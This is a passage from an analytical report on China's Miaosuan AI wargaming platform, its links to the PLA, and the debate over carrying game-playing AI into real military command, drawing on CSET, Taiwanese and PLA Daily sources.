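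The companion standard from CICC, on which CASIA was a deputy lead, suggests using language models as senior commanders that set goals, divide up tasks and allocate resources, while other algorithms would control the individual units. It also calls for tests against rule-based programs, learning agents and human experts, with enough repeated games to make the win rates statistically sound. The win rates that Wang and colleagues published cover programs but not human experts.

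The system standard also treats replays as training material. A replay must contain the starting position and every order, ruling and change in the units, with exact times, so that software can reconstruct the game. The system must be able to store and supply long sequences of such data for training large models. The sample developer kit includes tools for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on specialised examples. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, did not change their model's parameters, and WGSR-Bench only tests models. The standard does not name Miaosuan, but its sample kit is for a land wargame and probably derives from CASIA's own software.

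## Ties to the Chinese military and what outside analysts conclude

The PLA institution that helped to draft the system standard was a test and training base of the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the armed forces' main university for science and engineering. CICC also lists an institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that makes radar and other military electronics. The standard names only civilian or educational uses, but one of its aims is to let different wargame systems work together. An agent built for CASIA's platform could therefore be used in a military wargame that followed the same rules. This research cooperation has an obvious military benefit, but it is not evidence of operational use, because the standard is voluntary and it is unclear which PLA systems, if any, follow it.

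### Colleges, volunteers and money

Military colleges have also built programs that play CASIA's games. Breeze 1.0 came from the PLA's Information Engineering University, and Poxiao Xingchen 2.0 from the officers' college of the People's Armed Police. Yin and colleagues write that strong rule-based agents such as Breeze were open to challengers, and they direct readers to CASIA's Turing website. A college that lets outsiders play against its program has probably not put real war plans into it. Writing such a program still requires stating exactly when a platoon should hide, move or fire, which helps in teaching tactics as well as in AI research. It is unknown whether any of these rules later reached a combat unit.

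Yin and colleagues also recruited some of the volunteers for WGSR-Bench from military academies. In this case the military helped CASIA. The volunteers answered test questions, so the tie involved research rather than training.

The funding that researchers acknowledge is civilian. A National Natural Science Foundation of China grant for young scientists supported the 2023 survey, and a CASIA laboratory paid for the WarGraph study. This funding does not show who pays for the platform's servers, staff and tournaments, and it does not rule out a military purpose. Yin and colleagues write in the survey that wargame research could offer commanders a range of complete strategies.

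An older tie to the military involves CASIA rather than Miaosuan. The 2017 forum where Prophet played took place at the PLA's National Defense University, so officers who taught joint operations could see what such a program could do. That suggests an interest in training or research three years before the first clear trace of the platform.

### Miaosuan on state television

The state broadcaster's CCTV News wrote about Miaosuan by name in *从手工到智能 我军兵棋系统迈向“人机协同”新阶段* (December 2025), a report on how the PLA's wargames are moving from hand-played boards to human-machine cooperation. PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, does not seem to have done so.

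At a meeting in Xuchang, Henan province, 20 units and academies demonstrated their wargames. The exhibition included dozens of systems. According to CCTV News, 2025 was the first year in which the PLA and the Armed Police tried out wargames on a large scale. They follow a principle of "one battle, one game", under which designers write detailed rules for each operation within common standards. CCTV News does not identify these standards, so they may be unrelated to CICC's.

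CCTV News mentions Miaosuan in a single sentence, alongside a wargame for strategy and large campaigns and the commercial game *Mozi: Future Commander*. It praises the three for combining AI opponents, big data and real-time simulation, and says they cover land, sea, air, space, missile and electronic warfare. The Miaosuan games that researchers have described in detail are land battles, so the list probably describes the three systems' combined coverage.

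This is the closest public link between Miaosuan and the PLA's own wargaming, but it is loose. CCTV News calls the three systems Chinese-developed but does not say that the PLA owns or uses them, or that Miaosuan was exhibited in Xuchang. The sentence also includes *Mozi*, which makes it hard to read as a list of military equipment. If PLA units do train on Miaosuan, the most likely users are junior officers, because the pieces in its games are platoons and squads.

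### Training, recruitment and military-civil fusion

In a 2019 China Brief article, Kania described AI wargames mainly as training for an army without recent combat experience. She also saw a more ambitious aim, to "design" future war by trying out ways of fighting before the PLA had the forces to practise them. She judged that the PLA was doing this on a larger scale than the United States but was still speculating and experimenting.

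Kania warned that moving from games to the battlefield would be difficult because real combat is far more complex. She asked whether the PLA might overestimate how much the lessons of its games apply to war, and so misjudge the military balance. For example, if the blue force in a game were weaker or more predictable than the enemy it represents, red commanders would win often, and their superiors might take the results as a forecast of a real war.

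By 2021 outside analysts were paying more attention to "military-civil fusion" (军民融合), China's strategy of drawing on civilian companies, universities and laboratories for military purposes and sharing technology between the civilian and military sectors. In their report for the ISW, Kania and McCaslin found that several technology companies had worked with the PLA on wargames and simulations under this strategy, and that the PLA had benefited from advances in video games. They described the national contests as a form of defence education that encourages patriotism and brings military and civilian students together. They also reported that some PLA scientists and strategists hoped AI would become good enough to help with planning and command in war.

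In *China's military-civil fusion aids the growth of wargames*, a 2021 article published by the defence information company Janes, Cociani writes that wargames help the PLA educate its officers and try out AI and new theories, and also attract young graduates to the PLA and related institutions.

The contest organisers have described their aims in similar terms. Beijing Institute of Technology's *关于组织2023年第七届全国兵棋推演大赛“北理杯”京津分赛区比赛通知* (2023), the invitation to a regional round of CICC's national competition, describes the competition as having a "military-civil fusion" character. The first six competitions had drawn nearly 100,000 entries from sources including hundreds of military and civilian colleges. The organisers wanted to promote "military intelligentization" and train specialists in defence technology, and their slogan for the year referred to future commanders.

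According to a later article in War on the Rocks, the PLA's core concept of "multi-domain precision warfare" has also begun to influence China's small community of hobby wargamers. The concept calls for using networks of sensors and computers to find weak points in the American military system, then striking them with several kinds of forces.

None of these accounts describes the PLA recruiting anyone through Miaosuan. They all concern the national competition or Chinese wargaming in general. The platform would still suit a recruiter well, since it has records of how tens of thousands of people play, and a developer's agent is a direct sample of that person's work.

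### What Chinese articles and PLA notices add

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied Chinese military AI through documents written for Chinese readers. Its report *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed 130 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. Of those 59, authors from the PLA or its academies wrote 20, researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at other universities wrote 12.

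Many of these experts doubted that military AI was trustworthy enough to use. They worried that it might hit friendly troops or civilians, or make a war more likely to start or spread. They also thought that the PLA was poor at collecting and managing military data, and that its standards and testing were too weak. A platform such as Miaosuan could help with testing by letting developers run the same agent through many games. It would help less with the shortage of data, because its replays only record what units did in a simulation, and a system that has to recognise a real tank needs recordings from real sensors.

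Bresnick does not claim that the authors influence PLA policy, and their perceptions may be wrong or out of date. Criticizing the PLA can damage a career in China, so the published doubts deserve some weight. But a researcher who points to a gap may want funding to fill it. The articles also predate most Chinese work on language models as wargame players.

A CSET study of PLA technology contests does not name Miaosuan, though it could be misread as evidence about the platform. It covers 14 contests in notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and 18 more from Chinese news reports, mostly from 2023 to 2025. The second group includes Prophet–Battle Sage, listed as "Prophet – Sage of War" with a one-sentence description. The study deliberately leaves wargames to future research, so its findings, such as the PLA's strong interest in drones and in ways to stop them, rest mainly on other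 kinds of contest.

Some of the contests in the study lead openly to military purchases. Winners of an event for very cheap drones may enter procurement lists, and the organisers of a contest for unmanned vehicles promised its best equipment priority in a fast-track purchasing scheme. No such promise is known for the Miaosuan Cup. The PLA also invited bids for a platform to host AI contests, and the leading candidate was the Aerospace Information Research Institute, which, like CASIA, belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. An institute of the academy can therefore compete for this kind of PLA work, but the notice is not evidence that CASIA has done so.

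The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military, excerpted in Rocky Mountain Navy's *Wargame SITREP 25-55* (2025), states that the PLA is "almost certainly" working to add more AI to its wargames. According to the same passage, the PLA uses wargames and experiments to refine its plans and doctrine, with an emphasis on quantitative analysis. This judgement is about the PLA as a whole and does not depend on any one platform.

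For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024 and studied those concerned with command, intelligence, communications and targeting. Many were for "decision support systems", which gather information and suggest courses of action. Probasco and colleagues write that these systems are especially important to the PLA because it sees them as a remedy for weaknesses among its officers.

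One request, for a system to coordinate autonomous machines, comes close to the technology of wargame agents. The system had to support deep reinforcement learning and take feedback from people or agents directing a simulation. The PLA evidently wants methods like those that developers test on Miaosuan, although the request does not show that it wants Miaosuan's programs. Probasco and colleagues largely excluded requests about education and training, so an academy's order for a wargame would probably fall outside their study. They had no access to classified documents, and a request does not show whether the PLA received what it wanted.

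### Assessments from Taiwan

The Taiwanese analyst Hsieh (2023), in *美中的科技競爭與兩用技術*, describes two uses of computer wargames. The first is training people to make decisions, and the second is comparing plans by running many simulations with random events. Miaosuan's matches with human players resemble the first use. Its machine-against-machine games could also serve the second, since having an agent play a scenario a thousand times with each of two deployments would show which wins more often under the game's rules. That would be a step towards planning, though there is no public evidence that the PLA uses the platform in this way.

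In *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, Chai and Hsieh (2024) write that China is behind the United States in military AI and unlikely to change this soon, partly because of US technology restrictions. They still regard China as a growing threat to Taiwan and its neighbours. The PLA could make up for some of the gap by concentrating on particular areas or combining its existing equipment in new ways.

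Two Taiwanese officers, 周 and 林, recommend in *運用人工智慧技術導入電腦兵棋系統之研究* that Taiwan add similar AI to the computer wargames it uses before its annual Han Kuang exercises. Planners compare options in the wargames, and troops then test them in the field. The officers note that both China and the United States began with games from civilian companies.

Chang gives the most alarming assessment, arguing that AI systems such as Prophet shorten the PLA's decision cycle and can infer the position of forces they cannot see. That would undermine Taiwan's plans to preserve its forces by hiding them and let the PLA accurately predict the "asymmetric" methods a smaller navy hopes will offset a larger one. Chang recommends feeding such systems false data, deceiving them with decoys and building a Taiwanese platform.

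Chang's warning makes more sense as a forecast of where the technology could lead than as a description of what Prophet has done. The threat is plausible because locating hidden units is a basic task in a wargame. But Prophet's public record consists of a few matches in 2017, and the language models in WGSR-Bench were much worse than people at predicting an opponent's next move. A real fleet also has more ways to hide than a platoon on a hex-grid map.

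### From the game to the command post

Analysts disagree mainly about whether skill in such games would carry over to real command. Hsieh argued in 2021 that AI must first prove itself in computer wargames before it can contribute to military decisions. This is a reasonable minimum requirement, since a program that loses a simulated battle with fixed rules is unlikely to manage a real one. But a winning program may only have mastered the simulation. If the combat tables overrate tanks, for instance, a learning agent will come to rely on them, and further training will reinforce the mistake.

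CASIA's researchers acknowledge several limits that support Kania's caution. Yin and colleagues point out that a real battle involves damaged bridges, bad weather, low morale and unplanned reinforcements. These can upset a strategy that did not allow for them, and researchers have seldom studied their effect on wargame agents. Yin and colleagues add that AI researchers will need help from command specialists to relate an agent's ratings to a commander's abilities.

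The researchers judge language models more harshly. Yin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that weaknesses in spatial and multi-step reasoning "severely restrict" the reliable use of such models on the battlefield. They warned of "semantic detachment", meaning plans that read well but have no basis in the tactical situation. Newer models may reason much better about a map, but that would not remove the other difficulties, which come from the differences between the game and a war.

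One of these differences is the objective. In CICC's standard, the player's screen shows points for captured positions, surviving units and combat results, and an agent can aim for a high total. A commander has no scoring table to settle in advance whether a hill is worth the casualties, and sometimes has to decide while the political aim of the operation is changing.

PLA writers have argued over how much to leave to machines. A contributor to PLA Daily (2021) described decisions based only on a commander's experience as slow and dull given the amount of battlefield data. As evidence, the contributor wrote that the decision cycle took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. By 2020, drones in Nagorno-Karabakh could find and strike a target almost at once.

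The figures are a good reason to automate the search for targets but a weaker reason to automate command, because the speed of a drone strike has little bearing on how long it should take to plan a battle or decide whether to fight one.

A year earlier, a contributor to PLA Daily (2020) had warned that human supervision might weaken or disappear at every level from tactics to strategy. With less time to react, each side would be more tempted to strike first, and a machine's misjudgement could be disastrous. The writer feared that countries would adopt unreliable systems anyway to avoid falling behind. The writer also noted that AI trained on large amounts of data remains fragile when an enemy poisons the data, the weakness Chang wants Taiwan to exploit.

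The researchers and officers who appeared on CCTV News in 2025 favoured dividing the work between people and machines. At the Naval Aviation University, players of a manual wargame had found that calculating combat results took too long, so they gave that job to a computer and continued to make the decisions themselves. Wu Keyu of NUDT called AI in wargames unavoidable as war becomes more complex, but insisted that planning must not exclude people. Wu thought officers should learn to solve problems with a machine's help while keeping their own insight and foresight.

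This arrangement depends on officers who can tell when the machine is wrong. If the PLA wants decision aids because it doubts its officers' judgement, as Probasco and colleagues found, the officers who most need the advice may be the least able to check it. Miaosuan's mixed matches could give them practice at spotting mistakes, particularly if the agent on their side sometimes made bad suggestions.
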